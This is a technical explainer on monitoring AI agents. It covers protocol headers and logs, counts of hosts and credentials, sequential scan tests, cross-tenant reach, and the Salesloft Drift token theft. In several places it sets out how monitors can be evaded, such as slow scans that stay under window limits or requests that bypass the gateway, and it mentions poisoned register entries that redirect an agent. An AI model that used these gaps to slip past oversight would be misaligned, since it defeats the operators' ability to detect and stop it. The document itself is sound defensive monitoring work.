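A gateway is a server that passes requests between agents and their tools, so it can record calls from many agents in one place. In March 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol listed audit trails and gateway behaviour among the problems companies run into with it, and described this area as the least defined of their four priorities.

The protocol's revision of 28 July 2026 requires every web request for a tool call to give the method and the tool's name in its headers (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway can now count calls by tool without opening the body of the request. Servers must reject requests whose headers and body don't match, so the headers are a reasonable basis for a count. But the header for the checker's login would contain only the name of the command tool.

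The list of changes from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project also includes a less prominent one that may be more useful here, support for custom headers taken from a tool's arguments. If the firm's tool had a separate argument for the host, the firm could have it copied into a header, and the gateway could count distinct hosts directly. This works for tools with well-defined arguments but helps little with a tool that accepts any shell command.

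The same revision removed the protocol's sessions. Previously, a server gave each client a session identifier, which every later request had to include. OpenTelemetry's *MCP*, a list of fields for the protocol, has a field for that identifier, but servers on the new revision no longer issue one. Developers who want a server to keep state between calls now have a tool return a handle, such as a basket number, which the model passes back in later calls. If one call opens a connection to the payroll server and returns "connection 12", the next call may contain only that handle, so the monitor has to record which host it refers to.

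Trace identifiers can partly replace the old session identifier. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate standardizes the names used to send them with each request, so that one trace can follow a call from the agent's application through the tool server to whatever the server contacts. Each request should also name the client application, but a name such as "my-app, version 1.0" doesn't identify the user or agent behind the request.

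A firm can easily end up with no records. The revision deprecates the protocol's own logging feature, which will keep working for at least a year, and points developers to OpenTelemetry instead. According to Model Context Protocol's *OpenTelemetry*, a guide to the official Python kit, every server built with the kit creates spans automatically, but the operator must install an exporter to send them to storage. Even then, the default span for a tool call includes the tool's name but not the arguments.

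Gateways also miss requests that bypass them. Levine and colleagues found agents at their own company that sent requests straight to model providers instead of through the approved gateway. An inventory based on gateway traffic would have omitted those agents. That gateway handled requests to models, but a gateway for tools has the same weakness, and a tool that runs on the same machine as the agent may not use the network at all.

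### Cloud audit logs

Cloud providers have long kept audit logs of operations on their customers' accounts, such as starting a server or reading a stored password. An entry in Amazon's CloudTrail, for example, gives the time, the operation, the caller's identity, the identifier of the access key, the source address and any error. Because the provider writes the log, an agent can't keep an action out of it by failing to report it. The logs omit reads of individual stored files unless the customer turns on that recording. They also omit logins from one rented server to another on port 22, because these aren't requests to the cloud provider, but separate network logs can record those connections.

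| Field | OpenTelemetry tool span, by default | Gateway, from headers | Cloud audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and parent | From the nesting of spans | From the trace, if the sender includes it | Missing |
| User | Missing | From the access token, if it names one | The identity that logged in |
| Tenant | Missing | Missing, unless the token names it | The cloud account, which tenants may share |
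| Target | Missing | Missing, unless the tool copies it into a header | The cloud resource, without a port |
| Credential | Missing | The access token | The identifier of the access key |
| Result | Error type | Status of the reply | Error code, if any |

The cloud log records the credential and the target, and the trace records the agent and its parent, so the firm needs a way to join the two. Matching by time works poorly when several agents share a key and act in the same second. If the orchestration layer gives each agent session a fresh, short-lived key and records the key's identifier, every entry in the cloud log can be matched to exactly one session. The firm can do this before the standards settle, although it has to replace the long-lived keys its agents share today.

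## How many hosts and ports an agent touches over time

Once the service firm has events, it can count how widely each agent reaches. Breadth is the number of distinct hosts, ports or services that a principal touches in a time window. For hosts, with principal *p*, current time *t* and a window of length *w*, it is

$$B(p, t, w) = |\{h : p \text{ tried to contact } h \text{ between } t - w \text{ and } t\}|$$

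The bars mean the size of the set, so a host counts once however often the agent contacts it. The checker's breadth in Calder's second job was therefore three, even though it made four login attempts. Failed attempts have to count too, because otherwise an agent that tried 4,000 empty addresses would have a breadth of zero.

### Many hosts, many ports or many requests

Suppose one agent tries port 22 on forty of Calder's servers, and another tries forty ports on the payroll server. A monitor that counts only pairs of host and port records forty for each, even though the first agent has found out which servers accept remote logins and the second has found out which services one server offers. Plenty of maintenance jobs use port 22 on many servers, but few need forty ports on one server. The firm should therefore count hosts per port and ports per host separately, and set a limit for each.

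Security products have long tracked how many hosts and ports a source contacts. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) describes the default rules of Snort, an open-source intrusion detector, which flagged a source that contacted 5 addresses or 20 ports within 60 seconds. AWS's *GuardDuty finding types*, a list of alerts from Amazon's threat-detection service, has separate entries for a port sweep and a port scan.

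Total requests are another measure. *A Case for Network-wide Orchestration of Host-based Intrusion Detection and Response* (Timmons, Lukaszewski and Xie, 2025) tested a central controller against a flood of requests to a name server, which translates names into addresses. Software on each host raised an alert at more than 10 requests per second, and the controller then capped every host at 5 per second. A breadth monitor would have counted only one host, because all the requests went to the same server. The total is the right number to watch for floods, but for scans it has the same weakness as a rate limit, because it doesn't show how many hosts the requests reached.

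### Fixed, sliding and decaying windows

A fixed window resets its count at set times, such as on the hour. It needs little memory, but it can split a burst across two windows. If an agent contacts 40 hosts between 9:50 and 10:00 and 40 different hosts between 10:00 and 10:10, each hourly count is 40, although the agent has reached 80 hosts in twenty minutes.

A sliding window always ends at the present, so at 10:10 an hour-long one contains all 80. The monitor has to remember when the agent last contacted each host so that it can drop those not contacted in the past hour. A version that uses fewer resources keeps one set of hosts for each short interval and takes the union of the latest sets, as the monitor already does for sub-agents.

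A decaying window has no edge. Each host gets a weight of 1 when the agent contacts it, and the weight halves after every period *T* without another contact. The score is the sum

$$D(t) = \sum_h 2^{-(t - t_h)/T}$$

where *t*ₕ is the time of the last contact with host *h*. With *T* set to one hour, a burst of 50 hosts scores 50 at first and 25 an hour later. An agent that contacts 40 new hosts every hour slowly approaches a score of about 58. The drawback is that a score of 50 could mean 50 hosts just now or 100 hosts an hour ago, and an investigator would want to know which.

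### Why the firm needs several windows

If the firm limits each agent to 50 hosts in a sliding one-hour window, an agent can contact 40 new hosts every hour without breaking the limit and reach 960 in a day.

The firm can fix this by adding a daily limit, but the limit has to be much lower than 1,200, which is 24 times the hourly limit and would still allow the 960. A lower limit will work only if honest agents don't keep up their busiest hour all day.

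As the time window lengthens, the number of distinct destinations an ordinary computer contacts grows more and more slowly, at least over short periods. Sekar, Xie and colleagues found this in *A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment*, using a week of traffic from 1,133 computers in a university department in 2003. They explain that bursts of activity seldom last and that computers tend to return to destinations they have already contacted.

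They then compared several monitors, all set to catch any computer that contacted a new destination every ten seconds or faster. A 20-second window needs a limit of two destinations, which harmless activity often exceeds. On the first test day, that monitor raised about 1,200 alarms an hour. A 200-second window with a limit of 20 raised about 60, and a combination of windows of up to 500 seconds raised about 14. Sekar and colleagues couldn't check how many of these alarms were real scans, because the data were anonymous. Under their model, the longest window alone would give the fewest false alarms, and the shorter ones are there to stop fast scans sooner.

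The table applies the same idea to agents, with invented limits of 20 hosts in a minute, 50 in an hour and 120 in a day. The monitor raises an alert when an agent exceeds any of them.

| Activity | Most hosts in a minute | Most in an hour | Total in a day | First alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eleven-server check | 11 | 11 | 11 | None |
| 4,000 addresses at ten a second | 600 | 4,000 | 4,000 | Minute limit, after 2 seconds |
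| One new host a minute | 1 | 60 | 1,440 | Hour limit, after 50 minutes |
| 40 new hosts an hour | 1 | 40 | 960 | Day limit, after 3 hours |
| 4 new hosts an hour | 1 | 4 | 96 | None |

The last row shows that any set of limits will miss activity that is slow enough. It is also uncertain how well the university's pattern applies to agents. The longest window in that study was a little over eight minutes, and the people using those computers presumably went home in the evening. A maintenance agent probably returns to the same servers, but an agent that searches the web may reach new sites at a steady pace all night. The firm therefore has to measure its own agents before it sets a daily limit.

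### Scoring first contacts by success or failure

A breadth limit gives every contact the same weight, whether it succeeds or fails. Jung and colleagues noticed that most of a scanner's attempts fail because it has no list of the addresses in use, while an ordinary visitor usually has a working address. Their test combines these outcomes by multiplying likelihood ratios, as in the earlier key-read example, and adds a rule for when to stop.

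For each source, the monitor keeps a list of hosts already contacted and a running ratio that starts at 1. When the source contacts a new host, the monitor records whether the attempt succeeded and updates the ratio. It ignores later contacts with the same host.

Suppose a benign source succeeds in 80% of its first contacts and a scanner in 20%. A failure is then 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely from a scanner, so each failure multiplies the ratio by 4. Each success multiplies it by 0.2/0.8, or one quarter. After *f* failures and *s* successes,

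$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{outcomes} \mid \text{scanner})}{P(\text{outcomes} \mid \text{benign})} = 4^{\,f - s}$$

The monitor flags the source when Λ reaches an upper threshold, clears it when Λ falls to a lower one, and otherwise waits for the source to contact another new host.

The thresholds follow from the error rates that the firm will accept. Take any series of outcomes that ends with the ratio at or above the upper threshold, η. By the definition of the ratio, a scanner is at least η times as likely as a benign source to produce that series. Adding up all such series shows that the chance of flagging a scanner is at least η times the chance of flagging a benign source:

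$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{scanner}) \ge \eta \cdot P(\text{flag} \mid \text{benign})$$

Abraham Wald, who developed this method, showed that in practice the upper threshold η can equal the target detection rate divided by the target false alarm rate. For targets of 0.99 and 0.01, η is 99. Since the chance of flagging a scanner can't exceed 1, the chance of flagging a benign source can't exceed 1/99, or just over 1%. The same argument for missed scanners gives a lower threshold of 0.01/0.99, or 1/99.

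Three straight failures give a ratio of 64, which is too low to flag the source. A fourth raises it to 256, and the monitor flags the source. Four straight successes give a ratio of 1/256, and the monitor clears it. The monitor decides as soon as failures outnumber successes by four, or the reverse. Because each outcome multiplies or divides the ratio by four, the ratio overshoots the thresholds, and the actual chance of flagging a benign source is only 1 in 257.

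The checker's first three contacts were two successes and a timeout, so its ratio is 1/4 and the monitor waits. The third server responded to a retry half a minute later, but the failure stands because only first contacts count. This rule slightly overstates the checker's failures, but it also prevents a retry loop from turning one dead server into thirty failures.

Jung and colleagues' approximation gives an average of 5.4 hosts contacted before the monitor flags a scanner whose guesses succeed 20% of the time. On a more crowded network, where 40% of guesses succeed, the average rises to 11.8.

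### Results on two research networks

Jung and colleagues replayed a day of incoming traffic at two research laboratories. The larger, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, had about 6,000 active hosts among more than 130,000 addresses, so a connection to a random address nearly always failed. They compared the sequential test with Snort's 5-address rule and with Bro, another intrusion detector, which the laboratory had set to flag a source after 20 distinct hosts. For several common services, Bro counted only failed attempts. The results below cover sources that contacted at least four hosts.

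| Berkeley traffic | Sequential test | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scanners flagged, out of 121 | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Suspected scanners flagged, out of 692 | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Benign sources flagged, out of 2,811 | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Hosts a known scanner contacted before the flag, on average | 4.0 | 21.4 | 16.8 |

The first row is good evidence for the sequential test, which found every known scanner about five times sooner than Bro. It is poor evidence of Bro's accuracy, because the known scanners were the ones Bro had flagged. The second row is weaker evidence for the test, because Jung and colleagues labelled a source as suspected if it had failed to reach at least 80% of the hosts it tried, and then ran a test that looks for failures. They admit that this argument is "nearly circular". At the smaller laboratory, the test flagged all 7 known scanners, 234 of 236 suspected ones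 and none of 96 benign sources.

Of the 30 false alarms at Berkeley, 29 were web crawlers, which visit sites automatically to index them, or proxies, which pass on traffic for many users. As Jung and colleagues point out, crawlers do scan the site, so whether they count as false alarms is partly a question of policy.

The sources in the laboratory study were outsiders, while Calder's agents work inside the network with a list of servers, which can go out of date. *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Alsaleh and van Oorschot, 2011) re-examines the method because many networks now have hosts and services that come and go. If Calder retires four servers that are still first on the list, a benign agent fails to connect four times in a row and the monitor flags it. One broken firewall rule could have the same effect, because the calculation treats failures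 as independent even when they share a cause.

Another difference is that the 2004 simulation stopped testing a source after reaching a verdict. An agent can change partway through a session, for instance when it reads a poisoned register entry, so the firm would have to restart the test after each benign verdict. Each restart creates another chance of a false alarm. An agent that fails in 20% of its first contacts would go through about 600 tests in 4,000 contacts, and the monitor would probably flag it falsely at least once. If it fails in only 2%, a false alarm is very unlikely.

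### Counting hosts approximately with HyperLogLog

Counting distinct hosts exactly requires storing each host's identity. That is a trivial amount of data for Calder, but it may not be for a provider that tracks millions of agents, some with very large counts, over several windows.

HyperLogLog is an algorithm that estimates a distinct count using a small, fixed amount of memory. A hash function turns each address into a string of bits that looks random. With 1,024 registers, the first ten bits determine which register is used. The algorithm finds the position of the first 1 in the remaining bits, and the register keeps the highest position it has received. Half of all strings have their first 1 in position one, a quarter in position two, and only about one in a thousand in position ten. A register with a value of ten has therefore probably received about a thousand distinct addresses. Repeats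 have no effect, because the same address always gives the same bits.

One register is a very rough guide, so the algorithm combines all of them. With *m* registers holding the values *M*₁ to *M*ₘ, the estimate is

$$E = \frac{\alpha\, m^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} 2^{-M_j}}$$

where α, about 0.72 for large *m*, corrects a constant bias. Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues, in *HyperLogLog*, proved that the typical error is about 1.04 divided by the square root of *m*. For 1,024 registers that is 1.04/32, or about 3%. If the true count is 5,000, the estimate will fall within about 160 of it roughly two times in three. Four times as many registers would halve the error.

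The formula fails for small counts, such as a limit of 50, so Flajolet and colleagues count empty registers instead in that range. If *V* of the *m* registers are empty, the estimate is *m* ln(*m*/*V*). For example, 975 empty registers out of 1,024 give an estimate of about 50 hosts.

At that size, though, the firm gains nothing from the method. The 1,024 registers need five bits each, or 640 bytes, while fifty four-byte addresses take up only 200. Approximate counting starts to save memory at around 160 hosts per counter, and saves a lot once the count reaches the thousands.

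HyperLogLog counters are also easy to merge. Taking the higher of two counters' values in each register gives the same result as running one counter on both sets. The firm can combine the counters of twenty sub-agents into one count for their parent without counting shared hosts twice. It can also keep one counter for each hour and merge the latest 24 into a daily window, which takes about 15 kilobytes per agent. According to Karppa and Pagh (2022), some newer methods may be more accurate for the same memory, but they can't be merged, which would rule them out here.

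A merged counter contains no list of hosts, so the firm still needs the events. Investigators use them to see which servers the agent reached, and the sequential test needs them to determine whether a contact is the agent's first with a host.

### Three agents that are hard to judge

Calder's register is out of date, so the administrator asks an agent to find every machine in a range of 256 addresses. Forty respond, a success rate of 16%. The sequential test will almost certainly flag the agent within its first few contacts. The agent is indeed scanning the network, but the administrator's request was reasonable.

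Contacting many hosts is often legitimate. Jung, Milito and Paxson (2008), in *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, found that more than 99.5% of the computers at one company contacted fewer than 60 others in ten minutes. Of the nine entries in the data that exceeded that, four were the company's own vulnerability scanner under different labels, three were mail servers and two were internal web crawlers. An exemption for an inventory agent would be safer if it covered only one address range, one port and one afternoon, because a fully exempt agent could scan anything if it were hijacked.

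A web research agent may open 300 sites in an hour, and each page may load images from several more hosts. Nearly all of these connections succeed, so the agent usually passes the sequential test, but a limit of 50 hosts would stop it in minutes. Raising the limit to 1,000 for all traffic would allow a scan of Calder's servers. The firm can instead count outside and internal hosts separately, with a high limit for websites and a limit close to zero for port 22 on internal machines. The 2008 study also recommends separate settings for different applications, since some connect to new hosts much faster, or fail to connect much more often, than others.

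The third agent already has a list of live hosts. Suppose its job is to check the eleven servers that have no stated purpose, but it logs in to all forty in the register. Every login succeeds, so the sequential test clears the agent after the fourth server. Its breadth of 40 is also under the hourly limit.

The 2008 study was designed for sources like this one. It adds a second sequential test, based on how quickly a source contacts new hosts, and multiplies the two ratios together. If a benign source makes λ₀ first contacts a second and a fast scanner λ₁, the ratio for speed after *n* first contacts in *T* seconds is

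$$\Lambda_{\text{speed}} = \left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_0}\right)^{n} e^{-(\lambda_1 - \lambda_0)T}$$

The ratio rises with each new host and falls as time passes, so a short burst isn't enough to trigger an alarm. In traffic from the company, the test based on failures missed three of five targets, including two web crawlers that stood in for worms with a target list. The combined test found all five, with 3 false alarms instead of 21. In traffic from an internet provider, the combined test missed one of five. Ten targets is a small sample, and the study also describes sources with few failures and a low rate that neither test detects.

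Speed is probably a weaker signal for agents than it was for those computers, because an honest agent can send eleven logins as one batch and has no reason to pause between them. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) uses speed differently, pairing a sequential test with a limit on the rate of connections. The firm could use such a limit to reduce the number of servers an agent reaches while the test is still undecided, but this would also slow honest work.

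### Comparing breadth with the assigned task

The orchestration layer has a piece of information that the network monitors in these studies lacked, namely what someone asked the agent to do. Let *H* be the set of hosts that the agent contacted and *A* the set that its task calls for. The firm can then count only the hosts outside the task:

$$B_{\text{outside}} = |H \setminus A|$$

| Agent | Hosts in an hour | Sequential test | Hosts outside the task |
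|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of the 256 addresses | 256 | Flags it | 0 |
| Web research | 300 or more | Usually clears it | Any internal server |
| Eleven-server check that reaches all forty | 40 | Clears it | 29 |

For the third agent, the count of 29 is far more informative than the total of 40. The firm could set this limit at two or three hosts instead of 50. The inventory agent passes without a general exemption, but if it tries an address belonging to the bakery chain, that contact counts against it.

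*A* is hard to write down because the administrator typed a sentence, and something has to turn it into a list of hosts. For the eleven servers, ordinary software can select the register entries that have no stated purpose. If the agent makes the list after reading the register, a hostile instruction in one of the entries could add hosts to the list as easily as it could direct the agent to them. The firm should set the list before the agent reads any data, and record later additions as events.

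Some tasks don't come with a list of hosts. If the administrator asks why payroll is slow, the agent may have to trace the problem from the payroll server to a database, then to a storage system that nobody mentioned. The firm could give such a task a small allowance, perhaps ten hosts, and require the administrator's approval for more. She would see which servers the agent was asking to reach and why, which is easier to judge than an alert that an agent has exceeded 50 hosts.

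## Rates of credential access and reach across tenants

An agent that stays on one server and reads every password stored there has a breadth of one host. To notice it, the firm has to count credentials as well as hosts. Some credentials open the data of many customers, so the firm also has to count tenants.

### Finding, reading, issuing and using a credential

People use "credential access" for four different events. Suppose Calder's administrator asks an agent why payroll is slow. The agent opens a settings file on the payroll server, and the file happens to contain the database password. The agent has found a credential, and the only trace may be that it opened the file.

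The agent could instead read a credential from the firm's secret store, a program that keeps credentials and provides them on request. The store logs who asked for which credential. If the agent requests a new key for the database, the identity system issues the key and logs that it did. When the agent uses the password or key to log in, the database records the login in its own log.

| Event | Where the record is | Informative count | Harmless work that looks the same |
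|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Host: commands and opened files | Distinct places searched | A check for passwords left in files |
| Reading | Secret store | Distinct credentials per principal | A job that replaces every old key |
| Issuing | Identity system | New credentials requested for other identities | Setting up accounts for new staff |
| Using | Target system | New hosts per credential; principals per credential | A server that moved; a shared service account |

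Searching for credentials is a better sign of intent than finding them, because an agent can come across a password by accident but seldom searches every file on a disk for the word "password" without meaning to.

When measuring credential reads, the firm should count distinct credentials rather than reads, because an agent that retries the same read thirty times still holds one key. The total number of keys issued is also a poor measure. If the orchestration layer gives every session a fresh key, the total mostly reflects the number of sessions. Agents request tokens that belong to another account much less often.

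The right limit on credential use depends on what the credential is for. If the firm issued a key to one session on one machine, a single login from a second machine is strong evidence that someone copied the key. But when forty agents share a service account, forty principals per credential is normal.

The firm can also compare the logs with one another. If the database accepts a key from a machine where no agent read or received that key, the key got there some other way. This check doesn't depend on any rate, but it fails for passwords that people type in.

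### Ten reads in an hour

Suppose agents in the maintenance role read two secrets an hour on average, and the monitor raises an alert at ten. The simplest model of such counts is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that reads happen independently and at a steady average rate. If *N* is the number of reads in an hour,

$$P(N \ge 10) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{2^k e^{-2}}{k!} \approx 0.0000465$$

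or about 0.005%. An honest agent would set off the alert once in roughly 21,500 hours. But 10,000 agents that run all day produce 240,000 agent-hours, and so about 11 false alarms a day. If one agent a day really were harvesting passwords, eleven of the twelve alerts would be false.

Eleven alerts is still manageable, but real access comes in bursts. Suppose an agent reads four secrets at the start of every job and starts a job every two hours on average. It still averages two reads an hour, but now three jobs in the same hour are enough to pass the limit.

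The average can also hide differences between agents. If a tenth of the agents in the role read 11 secrets an hour and the rest read one, the role again averages two.

| How honest agents read secrets | Chance of ten or more in an hour | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| Singly, at a steady rate | 0.005% | 11 |
| Four at a time | 1.4% | 3,450 |
| Singly, but a tenth of the agents are much busier | 6.6% | 15,800 |

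The limit and the average are the same in all three rows, so an average alone is not enough to set a limit.

Data from a real company are at least as uneven. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) studied logins between machines at Dropbox. About 30 combinations of source, destination and username, all routine automation, accounted for over 16 million of some 19.5 million logins.

In the four-at-a-time case, the firm could raise the limit to 21 reads, which would cut false alarms to about three a day, but a hijacked agent could then take fifteen different credentials in an hour without triggering an alert. Counting distinct credentials would weaken detection less. If each uncompromised agent reads the same four credentials for every job, its distinct count stays at four, and the firm could lower the limit.

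This doesn't help if each job needs different secrets, as when an agent maintains a new server every half hour. In that case the firm can count only the credentials that the assigned task doesn't call for, as it does with hosts.

### Principals, credentials and tenants as a graph

A stolen password for one test server and a stolen key to every customer's backups each count as one credential. The firm can tell them apart only if it knows which tenants each credential gives access to.

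It can draw this as a graph with three kinds of node: principals, credentials and tenants. Each use of a credential is a triple (*p*, *c*, *t*), which means that principal *p* used credential *c* on the data of tenant *t*. If *E* is the set of triples in a time window of length *w*, the principal's cross-tenant reach is the set

$$R(p, w) = \{t : (p, c, t) \in E \text{ for some } c\}$$

Suppose the firm's backup agent has a key, bk-1, that opens the data of all 300 tenants. One night's log includes these events:

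| Principal | Credential | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | ro-7 | Calder |
| Backup agent | bk-1 | Calder |
| Backup agent | bk-1 | Bakery chain |
| Checker | bk-1 | Calder |

The last row should worry the firm. The checker's reach is still one tenant, because it has opened only Calder's data. But it now holds a key that opens 300. The firm should therefore keep a second set, the tenants that a principal could open with the credentials it holds:

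$$Q(p, w) = \{t : p \text{ held some } c \text{ that opens } t\}$$

"Held" means that the principal read, received or used the credential during the window. The checker's *Q* jumps from 1 to 300 when the checker gets bk-1, before it has accessed another customer's data.

The two sets are easy to confuse in software. If the monitor stores the graph as separate links, checker to bk-1 and bk-1 to bakery chain, a search along the links will make it look as if the checker opened the bakery's data, when only the backup agent did. To count actual reach, the monitor has to keep the agent, credential and tenant of each event together.

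### Forbidden tenants and shared services

Calder's agents have no business with any customer's data but Calder's. If the checker opens the bakery chain's register even once, it has broken an isolation rule, and the firm doesn't need a window, an average or a baseline to know it. With *A* as the set of tenants that the principal may reach, the rule is

$$|R(p, w) \setminus A| \ge 1$$

Access control should refuse any request that crosses tenants. An alert that one succeeded therefore means that the control failed or that somebody attached the wrong tenant to a record, and the firm would want to fix either problem. The firm should count refused attempts separately, because they show that the agent tried to reach another tenant even though the control worked.

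The backup agent is harder to judge. Its job is to reach every tenant, so *A* contains all 300 and the isolation rule can never fire, whatever a thief does with bk-1. A high tenant count isn't suspicious either, because the agent reaches all 300 every night.

The remaining check is how the credential bk-1 reaches tenants. It normally reaches 300 tenants from the backup server between midnight and 4 a.m., so reaching the same 300 within five minutes at noon, from a machine that has never used it before, is almost certainly abnormal. These are judgements about what is usual, so they will sometimes be wrong in a way that the isolation rule is not.

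### The Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025 thieves reached the data of hundreds of companies through one shared service, Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites. Many Drift customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their own customer records. For each connection, Drift, which is owned by the software firm Salesloft, held an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program act inside another without a password.

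In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's threat-intelligence staff (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) report that a group they call UNC6395 used stolen Drift tokens from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce systems. The group queried support cases, customer accounts, users and sales opportunities. It then searched the stolen data for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys, passwords and access tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

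Two days after publishing, Google reported that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email integration and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens gave access only to the mailboxes that customers had linked to Drift, not to the rest of a company's domain. Google still advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

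In this account, the chat agent mattered because of the tokens stored behind it, not because it did anything wrong. In the graph's terms, anyone who held Drift's tokens had a *Q* of hundreds of tenants.

Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the company's page of security notices, reports that the thieves had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. They later entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the tokens from there.

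Cloudflare (2025), an internet-infrastructure company and one of the victims, published its own timeline. Someone logged in to its Salesforce system with the Drift credential at 22:14 on 12 August and listed the types of record in it. More queries followed over the next two days. On 17 August the thief logged in from a different address and exported the text of the company's support cases in just over three minutes.

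Cloudflare could have detected the intrusion by checking for a credential's first use from a new host, but not by counting credentials, because the thief needed only one to get in. Salesloft says that all genuine Drift traffic should come from a known list of addresses, and that customers should treat any other login with a Drift token as suspect. That rule would have raised an alert at the login on 12 August, more than four days before the export.

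The companies involved could each observe a different part of the theft:

| Organisation | What it was placed to observe | What lay outside its view |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | The break-in to its own systems | Requests that went straight from the thieves to Salesforce |
| Salesforce | Use of Drift tokens across all its customers, with source addresses | The theft of the tokens from Drift |
| Cloudflare | Logins and queries in its own Salesforce system | The same activity at other companies |

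The thief logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system from two IP addresses, both of which are on Google's list of twenty for the whole campaign. So one source was using many tokens, each for a different company. Salesforce was best placed to notice this because it received the requests. Google doesn't explain in its account who first spotted the pattern or how.

Even for Salesforce, a plain count of tenants per address would have been ambiguous. Drift's own servers presumably used hundreds of customers' tokens every day, so the thieves' count may have looked much like Drift's. One of the thieves' addresses belonged to Amazon's cloud, where Drift also ran. To tell the two apart, Salesforce would have needed Drift's list of addresses or a record of which addresses normally used Drift's tokens.

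On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens. In a notice that day, Salesloft told customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but gave no hint that anyone had stolen the old tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare had no reason to connect the notice with its own systems. It learned of the theft when Salesforce and Salesloft told it on 23 August, six days after the thief had taken the data. Cloudflare searched the exported text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which customers or staff had pasted into support cases. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

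Salesforce played a more visible part in a later case. TechRepublic's *Salesforce Confirms New Breach Linked to Gainsight Apps* (2025) reports that Salesforce investigated unusual activity through apps from another vendor, Gainsight, in November of that year. In the notice quoted in Security Affairs' *Salesforce alerts users to potential data exposure via Gainsight OAuth apps*, Salesforce says it revoked all of the apps' tokens when it detected the activity, whereas a single customer could have cut off only its own connection.

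### Detectors that cloud providers sell

A firm that runs its agents on a large cloud platform can start with the provider's detectors. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* lists several that concern credentials, and they fall fairly neatly into the four events:

| Event | The detector fires when an agent... | Default severity |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | runs a command that searches for private keys or passwords | None listed |
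| Reading | fetches a service account's token from the metadata server | Low |
| Issuing | generates an access token for another service account | Low |
| Using | makes an unauthorised call to an outside project | Low |
| Using | collects repeated permission errors across several methods and services | Medium |

The metadata server is a local service that gives programs on a rented machine their tokens. Google Cloud groups resources into projects. If the service firm gives each tenant its own project, the detector for unauthorised calls already tests the isolation rule. It would also be sensible for the firm to raise that alert's severity, because Google generally treats it as a minor finding, but here it could mean that one customer's agent is trying to open another customer's data.

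As described, most of these detectors respond to a single action, and only the permission-error detector clearly depends on repetition. None counts the distinct secrets each agent accesses. Google Cloud's *Overview of Event Threat Detection* mentions "windowed profiling" among the methods its log-based detectors use, but gives no thresholds that a customer could compare with the ten-an-hour example.

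The low severities are reasonable for single events. For the metadata alert, Google Cloud advises customers to look for other findings on the same agent at around the same time, because these may distinguish an attack from bad practice. This leaves the aggregate monitoring to the customer. The service firm could automate it by sending the findings to its own monitor as weak evidence.

Microsoft works out a baseline for each agent that has an identity in Entra, the company's system for managing logins. It then flags an agent that signs in more often than usual, reaches resources it doesn't usually reach, or tries and fails to reach resources it has no permission for. It also flags an agent that signs in on behalf of a user whose own account already looks risky.

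All of Microsoft's agent detections run offline, so they can't block a sign-in as it happens. Google promises findings in "near-real time", though its sensor can take up to a minute to start. Google also still labels all of its agent detectors as previews. Neither company's description of its detectors includes recall or false positive rates.

Microsoft has a related detection for ordinary users, which looks for tokens used from unfamiliar places. Microsoft says this detection used to produce more noise than others by design, and that even after improvements an unusually large share of its alerts may be false. Suspicious use is easier to detect with Salesloft's rule, because a chat service has a fixed list of servers, while people carry their laptops around.

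### Following logins from machine to machine

Attackers inside a network often use one machine to get the credentials for the next, a technique called lateral movement. Each login in the chain can look normal, so a monitor has to link the logins.

Ho and colleagues found that alerting on every login that is new for an account would have produced over 24,000 alerts in the Dropbox data, or more than 1,600 a month. People come back from holiday, take a turn on call or repair a machine they rarely use, and each of these creates a login that nobody has made recently.

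The Hopper system looks for a chain of logins that switches to a new account and also reaches a machine that the person who started the chain doesn't normally use. An attacker who has taken over an employee's laptop usually wants a machine that the employee can't access, and needs somebody else's credentials to reach it.

Suppose Alice's laptop logs in to a build server as Alice. Three hours later, the build server logs in to the payroll server as Bob. Hopper handles this in four steps:

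1. It draws each login as an arrow from one machine to another, labelled with the account and the time.
2. For the payroll login, it finds every login that arrived at the build server in the previous 24 hours. Dropbox ended remote sessions after that long, so an older login couldn't have led to this one.
3. It follows the chain back to Alice's laptop and treats Alice as the person responsible.
4. It raises an alert because the chain switched from Alice to Bob and reached a machine that Alice hadn't used in the past month or so.

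If Bob had also logged in to the build server that morning, the payroll login could be his own. Standard login records don't show which it was. In these unclear cases, Hopper scores how rare the chain's logins are compared with those of the past month, and alerts only on the most unusual. The organisation sets a daily budget for these alerts based on how many its staff have time to read. In the main test, the budget was five a day.

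The data covered 784 million successful logins among 2,327 machines over 15 months. Ho and colleagues removed routine automation and logins that gave nobody real access, such as print jobs, which left about 3.5 million. They added 326 simulated attacks to the one Dropbox's security testers had carried out. For comparison, they ran an earlier detector by Siadati and Memon, which checks each login separately for anything unusual.

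| Detector | Attacks caught, out of 327 | False alarms in 13 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 309 | 3,560 |
| Earlier detector, at about the same number of false alarms | 156 | 3,556 |
| Earlier detector, set to catch as many attacks | 309 | 27,927 |

Hopper had a recall of 94.5% and raised about nine false alarms a day. The earlier detector raised nearly eight times as many at the same recall. Both detectors used the same cleaned data, so the comparison is good evidence for judging logins in chains.

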